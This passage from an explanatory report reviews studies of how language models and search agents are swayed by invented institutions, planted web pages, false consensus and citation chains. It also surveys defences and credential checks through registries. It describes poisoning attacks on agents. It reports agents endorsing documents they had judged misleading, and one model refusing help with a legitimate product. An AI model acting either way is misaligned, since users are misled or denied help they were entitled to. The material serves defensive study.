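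Kumar and Chopra found evidence against a fourth possibility, that models rely on labels only when they don't know the answer. They counted only questions that a model had already answered correctly, and seven of the eight models still switched often, so knowing the answer is not enough protection. The possibility arises because the fictional facts in *Whose Facts Win?* left models nothing but labels to use, whereas many of the cited claims were familiar.

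The task and the wording are the best-supported explanations. The metric is also a serious possibility, but nobody seems to have tested it. A firmer answer would need an experiment that varied each of the three separately in the same models. Until then, the flat result applies to single citations attached to single claims and does not show that models ignore prestige in general.

### Stated and revealed preferences

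A model's stated preferences about sources can differ considerably from its revealed preferences. Its stated preferences are its replies when an operator asks which sources it trusts. Its revealed preferences are the changes in its answers when a source's name is attached to the information.

*Whose Facts Win?* compared the source preferences that models stated when asked for their opinion with those they revealed when answering questions. The comparison covered 195 cases, with 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the revealed one and significantly stronger. In 38 cases, the model had a significant preference one way when answering questions and the opposite way when asked for its opinion. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured information from younger people, but rated older people as more credible.

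Khan and colleagues also found that agreement between models' stated preferences and their choices varied widely between models and kinds of source. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between stories. A chatbot that says it would distrust an unknown health council might still repeat the council's advice, so the operator needs to test it with documents.

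### Larger and newer models

Larger models seem better at spotting false medical advice. Omar and colleagues found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted false claims more than 45% of the time on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted them less than 25% of the time. According to an editorial reposted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, the general-purpose GPT-4o did best, and models tuned for medical use did consistently worse than general ones.

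But larger models also tend to respond more strongly to the names of sources. Khan and colleagues found this for text, and Liao and Cao found it for mastheads. The two trends are compatible, since a model that has learned more medicine has probably also learned more about the reputations of newspapers and journals. Khurana and colleagues, however, found that size did not predict how well a model handled made-up citations.

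Training can matter as much as size. Two of the models that Khan and colleagues tested were both built on Llama-3.1-8B, but their preferences differed markedly after different companies trained them further. The gap between Gemini-3.1-Pro and Grok-4.20 on the "verified source" test is also far too wide for general ability to explain.

Most of the models in these studies are small or already superseded, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The wide variation between models is more useful, because it means an operator shouldn't assume that a new model resembles GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.1-Pro in this respect without testing it.

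### Attempts to reduce the effect

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, the models' preferences barely changed and sometimes grew stronger. *Whose Facts Win?* reports that telling models to assess the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Liao and Cao had more success with a prompt meant to reduce the influence of mastheads.

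Instructions seem to work better when they specify what a model should consider. In a shopping test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when instructed to prioritise price. Telling a model to check whether the evidence supports the claim might therefore work better than telling it to ignore the letterhead, though none of these studies compared the two.

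Further training can reduce the effect of repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, researchers trained a copy of the small model Gemma-3-4B to respond to prompts with a repeated table as the original model did when the table wasn't repeated. They trained it with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced table from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government agency over no source. The training was designed to leave trust in official names unchanged, so it would not protect a model from an invented council.

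A third method, steering, changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Mammen and colleagues recorded that activity for correct answers written in the style of an expert or a novice, and took the average difference between the two. Subtracting this difference when a physician endorsed a wrong answer brought accuracy back towards normal. The recorded answers did not mention anyone's title, which suggests that models represent an expert's style and an expert's title in related ways.

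Kumar and Chopra found a similar pattern by comparing prompts with and without a source's endorsement, then removed it. Qwen3.5's rate of agreement with wrong sources on trivia fell from 42.7% to 5.2%, but GPT-OSS's fell only from 59.9% to 44.0%, and Gemma-4's hardly changed. A standard steering method for reducing agreement with users had a smaller effect on agreement with sources. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model from its developer cannot use it.

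Kumar and Chopra did not test whether their steered models could still learn from a source that was right, so it is unclear how much useful information a steered model would lose. If steering had made DeepSeek-R1 ignore physicians altogether, the model would have avoided the 35.6-point loss from their wrong answers but also missed the 38.1-point gain from their right ones.

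## What search and research agents do with false authority

Unlike the models in those single-prompt tests, a search agent can look up a source. If it came across the invented glucose report, it could search for the International Council for Glucose Safety, find no other mention of it, and give the report little weight. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents can often recognise a misleading document but seldom check one unless told to.

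### From search query to finished report

A research agent usually searches, reads and takes notes in a loop until it has enough material, then writes its report from the notes. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe each step as updating a "research state", which holds the agent's plan, evidence and notes so far.

Suppose a patient asks an agent whether a supplement can replace some of their diabetes tablets. The search results may show only the glucose report's title, web address and date. When the agent opens the report, it sees the council's name and the author's university, and this is the easiest time to look them up. The agent may then shorten the report to one line in its notes, such as "international study found patients could cut medication". When it writes its answer, it may have no record of who published the study or whether anyone checked.

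Agents differ in how much they condense the documents they retrieve. DeerFlow, an open-source agent from ByteDance, passes the documents to the component that writes the report. WebThinker, also open source, splits the question into narrower ones, condenses what it reads into a memory and drafts the report section by section. Condensing isn't always a disadvantage, because it can remove a false claim as easily as a warning sign.

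### One misleading document

Zhu and colleagues tested how often such agents adopt a false conclusion. They prepared a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and checked each by hand against authoritative sources. One was that a chemistry program had a new feature that solved a modelling problem. A language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, in four formats and under the names of invented institutions with high, medium or low authority. After filtering, the researchers added the remaining 5,933 misleading documents to the agents' search results without putting anything on the public web.

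DeerFlow and WebThinker were each tested with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, so quoting or refuting it did not count.

No report reached the false conclusion when no misleading document was available. Making one available raised the share of reports that did to 54.7%, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model. Further misleading documents added little, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

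The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent. The table shows how authority and format affected adoption when up to three documents were available. The authority rows all use the paper format, and the rows for other formats all use high-authority institutions.

| Documents | Six open-source combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, paper format | 61.0% | 54% |
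| Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog format | 53.0% | 41% |
| News format | 44.0% | 34% |
| Post format | 37.5% | 28% |

The instructions for generating the documents kept writing quality the same across authority levels and changed only the apparent publisher. The 14.8-point gap between high and low authority is therefore good evidence that an invented institution's name can change an agent's conclusion.

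The open-source agents still adopted 46.2% of the false conclusions when the publisher was something like an enthusiasts' forum. Making a document look like a research paper instead of a post raised adoption by 23.5 points, more than improving the publisher's standing did. Gemini Deep Research depended much more on the publisher and mostly resisted the low-authority documents. Its results are not directly comparable, because the researchers could not alter its web search and supplied the documents as local files instead. An agent might reasonably trust a file from its user more than a page it found online.

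Most of the failures came after retrieval. In five of the six open-source combinations, the agent retrieved a misleading document in at least 92% of tasks. It then adopted the false conclusion in 51% to 81% of those tasks, depending on the combination. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered.

Agents adopted the false conclusion in 85.5% of reports when the documents arrived just before writing, compared with 40.5% when they appeared in the first search and 44.2% when they appeared in later searches. An agent that reads a false claim early may still find something that contradicts it or pushes it out of the notes. WebThinker did much better than DeerFlow with early documents (27.7% against 53.3%) but slightly worse with late ones, so its advantage probably came from the work it did after reading the document rather than from rejecting it on sight.

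### Recognising a document as false and using it anyway

Before running the agents, Zhu and colleagues had five search-enabled models judge each document separately. All five classed all 5,933 documents as misleading. Three of these models were later used to run DeerFlow and WebThinker. A model could therefore adopt a document's conclusion in a report even though it had judged that document misleading.

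The researchers kept a document only if all five models rejected it, and sent the others back for revision, so the unanimous verdicts don't mean that these models detect every falsehood. A high detection rate would also be less impressive if the models rejected many genuine documents too.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured both kinds of error in systems that forecast share prices, elections and sports results from the news. They showed four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 97.9% of the fabricated articles, but also 45.7% of the genuine passages. The models could not search, and a model whose training ended months ago has difficulty distinguishing last week's real events from invented ones.

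A flag from these models has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1. If one passage in 20 were fabricated, about nine in ten flagged passages would be genuine, so a model has some reason to discount its own flags. Yet when the researchers told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models could often identify the false passage, but they did not use that information when forecasting.

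The forecasts relied heavily on the fabricated articles. Adding one article to the model's context reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of those on prediction-market questions. When the same system was run twice without the article, 17% of the share-price forecasts reversed by chance. In the simplest system, 95% of the written explanations gave the invented event as the reason for the forecast, and 6% included doubts about whether it had happened. Zhang and Stadie point out that the models' task was to weigh evidence, not to check it.

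A component that examines sources may still be unable to act on what it finds. One of the systems, rebuilt from the published description of a leading forecaster, combines ten agents with a supervisor. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

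A small pilot suggests that medical agents can have the same problem. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), researchers gave agents a false finding after the agents had answered correctly. When the finding appeared as a quotation from a radiologist, the agents deferred to it in 76.9% to 88.9% of cases. When the same claim appeared as output from a tool the agent had used, the rate ranged from 7.7% to 83.3%. The agents almost never recorded the conflict, and their explanations contradicted their earlier assessments. The pilot had only 20 cases and changed both the source and the way the finding reached the agent, so it can't show that the radiologist's title made the difference.

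### False consensus and citation chains

In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and put fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. The pages appeared to confirm one another, so no single page had to be very convincing.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of agreement with a single forged institution. They gave search agents built on 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with manipulated ones, or 308 cases per model. A manipulation succeeded if the answer recommended the product or service that the planted pages promoted.

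A single page from a forged institution succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. Apparent consensus, in which several seemingly independent sources agreed, succeeded 24.8% of the time. A citation chain, in which later sources cited an authoritative-looking first one, succeeded 37.2% of the time. The table shows some of the models. The overall figure also includes three manipulations that rarely worked, which used hidden text or misleading search previews.

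| Model | Forged institution | Apparent consensus | Citation chain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

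The models were more cautious about health than about consumer technology. Citation chains succeeded in 23.1% of health cases and 65.7% of consumer technology cases. In 15.0% of the citation-chain cases where the model did not recommend the product, its answer still moved noticeably towards the view the planted pages promoted.

The two models that best resisted the planted results seem to have done so for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described those results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average and probably relied more on its training, which would help less with a product that wasn't in its training data.

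A further test on Gemini 3 Flash compared agreement between different sources with repetition of one source. Planted recommendations succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single institution's page made almost no difference. This is more sensible than the behaviour in some single-prompt tests, where showing the same table twice changed a model's preference. But the model counted different-looking sources as independent when one person could have written them all.

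Repetition can also mislead an agent by hiding better evidence. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested search agents built on small open models, using questions answerable from Wikipedia. They then added reworded copies of a false claim to the collection the agents searched. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers. The page with the right answer was still available, but the copies filled the top search results and the agents stopped looking. In the three agents the researchers examined most closely, the share of runs that reached the right page fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight.

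When those agents did reach the right page, eight copies misled them no more often than one. The agents therefore failed mostly at searching, and weighing the retrieved pages better would not have fixed that. Yang and colleagues instead trained agents to keep looking for the original source, which cut the share of overturned answers to 29–31%. All the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so larger commercial agents may behave differently.

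*LaunderBench* (2026) includes ten real examples of circular citation, in which an unsourced claim entered Wikipedia and other publications repeated it. In six of them, Wikipedia later cited those publications as evidence for the claim. Given only the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini accepted seven of the ten and Claude Opus accepted one. With an added page about where each claim came from, GPT-4o-mini accepted one and Claude Opus accepted none. With the original unsourced Wikipedia text added instead, GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven, treating the origin of the error as another source that agreed. Ten hand-picked cases can't give a reliable error rate, and the models may already have known that some of these stories were false.

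Newer models still have trouble with apparent corroboration. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents on shopping questions with pages promoting invented brands. The simplest pages just asserted that a product was good. The most elaborate added ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback. In cases where it had seen the invented brand, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed it 29.7% of the time with the simple pages and 51.6% with the elaborate ones. GPT-5.6-sol's rate rose from 33.3% to 46.8%. Kimi-K3 showed no such increase.

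These rates are far above the 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and questions, and Bi and colleagues counted even weak recommendations such as "worth considering" as endorsements. A perfect score on one test therefore doesn't reliably predict how a related model will do on another.

### New events and obscure topics

Looking for independent sources works only if some exist. A search for the glucose council would return the council's own pages and little else. Researchers call this a data void, a topic for which searches return little or no reliable material.

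Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 such topics with harmless false claims and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, usually as a citation. That figure includes answers that expressed doubt, but only 26.8% of the 149 answers that cited or used the page's content included a warning or hedge.

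Expressing doubt in the question helped a little. ChatGPT added a warning to 53.8% of the relevant answers when the user was sceptical, compared with 21.4% when the user asked neutrally. For Gemini, the figures were 29.4% and 5.6%. Sceptical wording did not clearly reduce how often the planted page appeared.

The site hosting a page mattered much more than the page's contents. Pages on a long-established site appeared most often, and pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared. Adding statistics, citations and a summary made no detectable difference, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Search engines thus did much of the filtering, and little else stopped a false claim once it got through their ranking.

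The first report of a news event has nothing to confirm it, which creates a temporary data void. Searching more widely may then increase the risk of finding a false report. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, a simple system that searched once found the fabricated article in 17% of runs, while two multi-agent systems found it in 88% and 90%. Their many searches covered more of the subject, so they were more likely to find the false article along with the real ones. Reading more also reduced the article's effect. With the same models, one multi-agent system reversed 54% of forecasts that opposed the article after reading it, compared with 80% for simpler systems. This protection almost disappeared when the model was Grok 4.20.

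Search results can also mislead an agent when no one has planted pages in them. In late 2025, *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's answers to 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Searching switched 46 of the answers between yes and no, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. That is less than 5%, and the agent used a small model, but people might act on answers to questions like these.

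### Warning prompts and final checks

The simplest defence is a prompt that tells the agent to be careful. Zhu and colleagues tried one that told it to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, and to leave out or qualify weakly supported claims. They also tried a final check, in which a second agent searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected or removed the ones that failed. The table shows the results for DeerFlow, with ranges across its three models.

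| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Final check | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The two together worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. Intern-S1-Pro did slightly worse with both than with either alone. The final check searched the same results as the original agent, including the misleading documents, so it could find the false claim again and count it as support.

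Chen and colleagues had some success prompting models to examine sources and look for independent confirmation. This lowered the six manipulations' average success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The software around the model also mattered. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, made it 31.8 points more likely to follow a forged institution, while two other models became less likely to.

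A warning prompt may fail because the agent doesn't check, or because it checks and then ignores what it finds. Bi and colleagues recorded both whether agents checked and what they concluded. With the warning prompt, agents found independent evidence about the invented brand in about 17% of cases, up from about 2%. That rate was the same for simple and elaborate pages, but agents still endorsed the brand more often after seeing the elaborate ones (38.6% against 28.6%). The larger problem was that so few agents checked. Those that had already accepted a brand and then checked it often changed their minds, although there were only 23 such cases with the warning prompt.

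The prompt also made every agent's answers somewhat less useful and increased the amount of text the models processed by 24.5% on average. It made Kimi-K3 much more resistant but barely helped GPT-5.6-sol.

### Rejecting things that are real

Operators need to measure whether a system rejects too much as well as whether it resists planted pages, because a system that rejected everything would never fall for a false authority. Chen and colleagues checked for excessive rejection in a small additional test. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the two most resistant models in the main experiment, to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations.

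With clean search results, Claude denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was legitimate in eight of the ten cases, although OpenClaw is a real product. It gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. When several planted sources in the search results promoted an invented add-on, Claude rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten and included the command to install it.

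Claude's mistake seems to have been fairly specific. It did not wrongly reject anything in 11 clean cases involving another AI assistant and ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four OpenClaw tasks so that the add-on could only read information, Claude stopped denying the product's legitimacy but still gave no useful answer in three of them. Greater caution about software that can spend money or change files makes sense, but a user with a legitimate product still got no help.

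Automatic filters can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Zhang and Stadie had the forecasting model remove any passage it classified as fabricated before making its forecast. This removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles and cut reversals from 74% to 23%. It also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine articles about fresh news. When no fabricated article was present, adding the filter changed 27% of the system's decisions, while rerunning the system without it changed 18%. A similar filter on a health chatbot would probably remove the glucose report, but it might also remove a real diabetes drug warning issued that morning.

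## Checking a credential with search and registers

An agent can often tell an invented drug warning from a genuine one by looking up the publisher, even when the two read exactly alike. Professional fact-checkers work this way, and researchers have measured how much it helps them.

### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it and reading about it in independent sources. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew compared ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford University students. The participants thought aloud while they assessed live websites, and could search the web as they normally would.

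In one task, participants had ten minutes to compare articles about school bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy was the largest professional organisation of paediatricians in the world, with 64,000 members. The College had broken away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and had an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's article looked like a research paper, with an abstract, references and a doctor's name.

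Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five historians would not commit to either site, and 15 of the 25 students chose the College. In another task, participants assessed a website about the minimum wage, created by a public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for describing the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
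| Average score for describing the Academy, out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Seven of the historians never looked into who the College was. Seven also gave the article's references as a reason to trust it, although four of the ten were to an online dictionary, two news blogs and a legal advocacy group. One student thought the .org address meant a government agency might have subsidised the site.

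One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name and reading its Wikipedia entry. The search also helped him understand the article. When he returned to it, he thought its advice against singling out any group referred to gay pupils and others at higher risk of bullying. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

The American College of Pediatricians' *Amer Coll Peds criticism of Stanford study* (2023), a commentary defending the College, points out that the fact-checkers often left before reading the whole statement, while the students and historians tended to judge its content and context. This is a reasonable description of what the task rewarded, since participants scored points for describing the organisations correctly, not for working out whether the advice on bullying was sound. The study was also small, and its fact-checkers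 were professionals.

Other people can learn the method, at least in class. *A District-Wide Field Study in High School Government Classes* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) found that pupils who took six lessons in the method became better at judging online sources than pupils in ordinary classes.

### A procedure for an agent

Suppose a search agent wants to check the university affiliation on the invented glucose report. It could take six steps:

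1. Split the claim into the person, the role, the institution, the date and the subject. A professor who retired in 2019 would fail on the date, and a professor of civil engineering would fail on the subject.
2. Identify the institution through an identifier that the document's author did not supply. The Research Organization Registry (ROR) gives research organisations their own IDs, and anyone can search it for free.
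3. Take the address of the institution's website from that record. A link in the document could lead to an imitation.
4. Query the source that could confirm this particular claim. A university can confirm a post and a medical regulator can confirm a licence, but neither can do the other's job.
5. Rule out people and bodies with the same name by matching another detail, such as a department or an earlier paper.
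6. Record the verification status of each part as confirmed, contradicted, not found or never checked, with the page consulted and the date. The agent should keep this record with its notes on the document, since research agents can lose such details before they write.

Checking each part of a claim separately matters because false documents often contain true parts. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,880 misleading articles written by language models. Those the models made up from scratch mostly combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with invented people. An agent that looked up only the institution would have confirmed the part most likely to be true.

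Even an honest affiliation can be hard to match to a register record. ROR's *Affiliation parameter* describes a service that matches an affiliation, as an author might type it, to a ROR record. It correctly picks the University of Pisa, with a score of 1, for a department there, but also returns the University of Salento with a score of 0.82. It returns 11 candidates for "UCL School of Slavonic and East European Studies" and picks none. The service succeeds about 85% of the time, and ROR recommends that a person review the matches because so many institutions have similar names.

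That figure may be out of date. ROR (2025) announced a new matching method designed to produce fewer false matches, and Buttrick (2026), in *Single search now the default for affiliation matching requests*, reported that it had become the default. When ROR picks no match, an agent should still treat the affiliation as unresolved, because there may have been no good match or several.

### What each source can confirm

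The table covers the sources an agent is most likely to need. Crossref registers DOIs for publishers. A Legal Entity Identifier is a code that organisations need for many financial transactions.

| Source | What an agent can look up | What a match means | Where coverage is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROR | An organisation's name or ID | A research organisation of that name exists | Departments, one-person bodies and groups that do no research |
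| ORCID | A researcher's public record | The institution vouches for the post, if it added the entry itself | Most jobs and degrees |
| Crossref | A DOI, title or author | A publisher registered a work with those details | DOIs from other agencies |
| Retraction data | A DOI or title | A journal has retracted or corrected the work | Preprints |
| Accreditation databases | A college or university | A particular authority recognised it, usually for stated dates | Other countries and closed institutions |
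| Professional licence registers | A practitioner's name or number | The person may practise, sometimes with restrictions | Other countries or states, and researchers who need no licence |
| Company and legal-entity registers | A name or number | The legal entity exists | Informal groups, and small companies without a Legal Entity Identifier |

ROR is harder to get into than a company register. Anyone can request an entry, but according to ROR's *Requesting registry updates*, its reviewers look for evidence that several people have named the organisation in several reputable research outlets. So a record is some evidence that other people know of the organisation's research, but ROR (2020) warned that inclusion implies nothing about an organisation's reputation or the quality of its work.

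The registry had roughly 110,000 active records in early 2025, judging by figures from ROR (2025). New entries usually take four to six weeks to appear. ROR (2026) communicates mostly in English and holds most of its meetings during Western Hemisphere working hours, although it accepts names in many languages and wants to broaden its reach. Smaller institutions outside that hemisphere may be more likely to be missing.

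ROR records normally include a website, which the third step of the procedure requires. Some also list an internet domain that an agent can compare with an email address. In *ROR release 1.54 adds domains to over 2300 records*, French (2024) announced domains for 2,366 organisations, a small fraction of the registry, so an agent shouldn't draw conclusions from a blank domain field.

ORCID offers summaries of its records that mark each job and degree as validated or not, so an agent can tell issuer-confirmed entries from self-asserted ones. In ORCID's sample record, a job at ORCID is validated and an associate professorship at "New Arizona State University" is not. The summaries leave out anything the researcher has kept private.

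Institutions have validated few of the affiliations listed in ORCID. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) counted about 12.9 million affiliations in ORCID's 2024 public data, of which institutions had added 316,085, or about 2.5%. The average share was 1.71% at the top quarter of ranked institutions and 0.24% at the bottom quarter. A system that trusted only validated affiliations would reject nearly everyone, and would reject honest researchers at lesser-known universities most often.

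A verified email address can also help check an affiliation. About 2.9 million active ORCID records have one at a professional institution, according to ORCID, which now lets researchers display the domain without the full address. Many domains are still hidden because existing ones took on the privacy setting of the email address, and fewer than 5% of users make their addresses public. A university domain shows only some connection with the university, since a student or an administrator could have the same one as a professor.

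A green tick beside a publication in an ORCID record is easy to mistake for evidence of review. DataCite's *Why don’t my works have a trust marker in ORCID* explains that a work gets the tick if DataCite, an agency that registers DOIs for many repositories, adds it to the record automatically, but not if the researcher adds it by hand. The glucose report's author could upload the report to a repository, open an ORCID record and get a tick beside it, although nobody had reviewed it.

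A DOI that is missing from Crossref may still be real, because Crossref is one of twelve active DOI registration agencies (Crossref, 2025). An agent can instead enter the DOI at doi.org, which works for all of them. It should then check what kind of work the DOI identifies. Crossref has a separate category for preprints and similar material, and its *What is posted content?* describes how the publisher of a preprint adds a link when a journal version appears. If there is no link, the agent should also search for the title, because the publisher may not have updated the record.

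Retractions of journal articles are easy to look up, since Crossref's API now includes Retraction Watch's data. They are harder to spot from a preprint. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* found 30 retractions of work that had first appeared as preprints. The preprint servers clearly noted 11 of them, and only one of the retracting journals acknowledged that a preprint existed. An agent that has found a preprint should therefore look up the journal version separately.

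Licence registers are among the best sources for checking claims about practising doctors, but they are hard for agents to use. Many offer only a web form intended for patients. In the United States, individual states license doctors, so an agent has to work out which state's register to search. A genuine diabetes researcher who never treats patients may not appear in any register.

### Looking up the glucose report

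Suppose the agent now checks all five of the report's claims and finds the following.

| Claim | What the agent finds | Verification status |
|---|---|---|
| The council's name | No ROR record and no mention except on its own pages | Not found |
| Company number | A company with that name and number | Confirmed |
| Trial number | An entry that the council wrote, with no results | Entry confirmed, findings not found |
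| DOI | A file in a repository that does not review uploads | Confirmed as an upload |
| University affiliation | A real university whose staff directory does not list the author | University confirmed, post not found |

An agent that reported "three of five credentials verified" would be correct but badly mislead the patient, because the three matches are all for registrations and the failed affiliation check matters far more.

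The agent should also compare the trial's register entry with the report. If the report includes a result but the entry doesn't, the patient has only the council's word that the trial found anything.

If a directory doesn't list the author, the agent should check the affiliation another way, because directories often leave out visiting staff and clinicians who work at a partner hospital. Searching Crossref independently of the report might turn up earlier papers by the author that show the same university and subject. Those papers would support the affiliation, but they wouldn't show that this person wrote the report.

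### Why "not found" differs from "false"

A source contradicts a claim if the two can't both be true, such as when a university states that the author never worked there or a register shows that the author's licence was revoked. Finding nothing is weaker evidence against the claim, and its strength depends on how likely the agent was to find an entry if the claim were true.

Let *c* be the source's coverage, meaning the share of true claims that it lists. Let *s* be the chance that the agent's search finds an entry that is there. If the source never lists a false claim, the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is

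1 − *c* × *s*

The table applies this to a claim that starts with a 50% chance of being true. The ORCID coverage comes from SCImago Lab's count, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| Source searched | Coverage | Chance of finding an existing entry | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is true after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCID entries added by institutions | 2.5% | 100% | 0.975 | 49% |
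| University staff directory | 80% | 90% | 0.28 | 22% |
| Licence register, searched by name | 99% | 85% | 0.16 | 14% |
| Licence register, searched by number | 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 2% |

An agent can infer almost nothing from the lack of a validated ORCID entry. Probably fewer than 2.5% of researchers have one, because many have no ORCID record at all. ORCID advises publishers to respond to an empty summary by taking other steps to find out who the author is, rather than treating it as a sign of a problem.

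The last two rows use the same register, but searching by number instead of name cuts the remaining probability from 14% to 2%. A careless search can therefore make a complete register much less useful. The agent also has to choose a source that should list this kind of person or body. The council calls itself international and publishes research, so a genuine body like it would probably have a ROR record.

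### How well models do the checking

Researchers have studied how false sources mislead models more than they have studied how well models check credentials. Some systems don't look up sources and instead estimate credibility from the documents they already have. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each document by how closely it agrees with the other retrieved documents.

CrEst first turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then imagines a perfectly true document and estimates each real document's squared distance from it. The true document is unknown, so the method assumes that the average squared distance between two documents equals the sum of their separate distances from the truth. With three documents A, B and C, the distance of A from the truth is then

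(AB + AC − BC) / 2

where AB is the squared distance between A and B, and so on. A document's credibility score is 1 divided by its distance from the truth. The system can pass the score to a language model in words, such as "low credibility", or use it to change how much attention the model pays to the document.

The scores often helped the three small open models in the experiments. Mistral 7B's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 43.0% to 50.0% when it received the scores in words. Gemma 7B's rose from 48.8% to 70.3% on another set, but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on the first set.

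Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. It could fail badly on the glucose report. Suppose a search retrieves two nearly identical pages from the council, with a squared distance of 0.1 between them, and one page of standard diabetes guidance at a squared distance of 1 from each. The formula puts the council's pages 0.05 from the truth and the guidance 0.95 from it, so the council's pages each get a credibility score of 20 and the guidance gets about 1.

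In *VEX-Bench*, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rate how much institutional authority each article appeared to have, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people. Articles with higher ratings tended to name more real people and institutions. But the ratings were largely unrelated to whether a fact-checking agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, found support for the articles' claims, so a model can recognise signs of authority well and still learn little about whether an article is right.

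Checking individual claims has limits too. Some of the misleading articles were rewritten versions of real ones, and the agent found support for between 25% and 83% of their claims, depending on the rewriting method. A document can therefore pass most of its checks and still mislead readers on the point that matters. The agent could not settle some other claims because that would have required an expert or information that isn't public.

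### When the author controls the confirmation

A check is worthless if the document's author also wrote the pages that confirm the claim. One historian in Wineburg and McGrew's study did try to investigate the minimum-wage website, but she typed its name into a search engine as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got similar results and went back to the original article. A better query would have found independent sources, but it wouldn't help with the glucose council, since nobody else has written about it.

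The minimum-wage site also had an apparently separate parent, the Employment Policies Institute, whose website described it as a non-profit research organisation. The two sites' accounts matched, but one public relations firm was behind both. The fact-checkers visited six sites on average before concluding this. One followed a reference to a radio interview in which a *New York Times* reporter described visiting the institute's office and finding no sign of it there.

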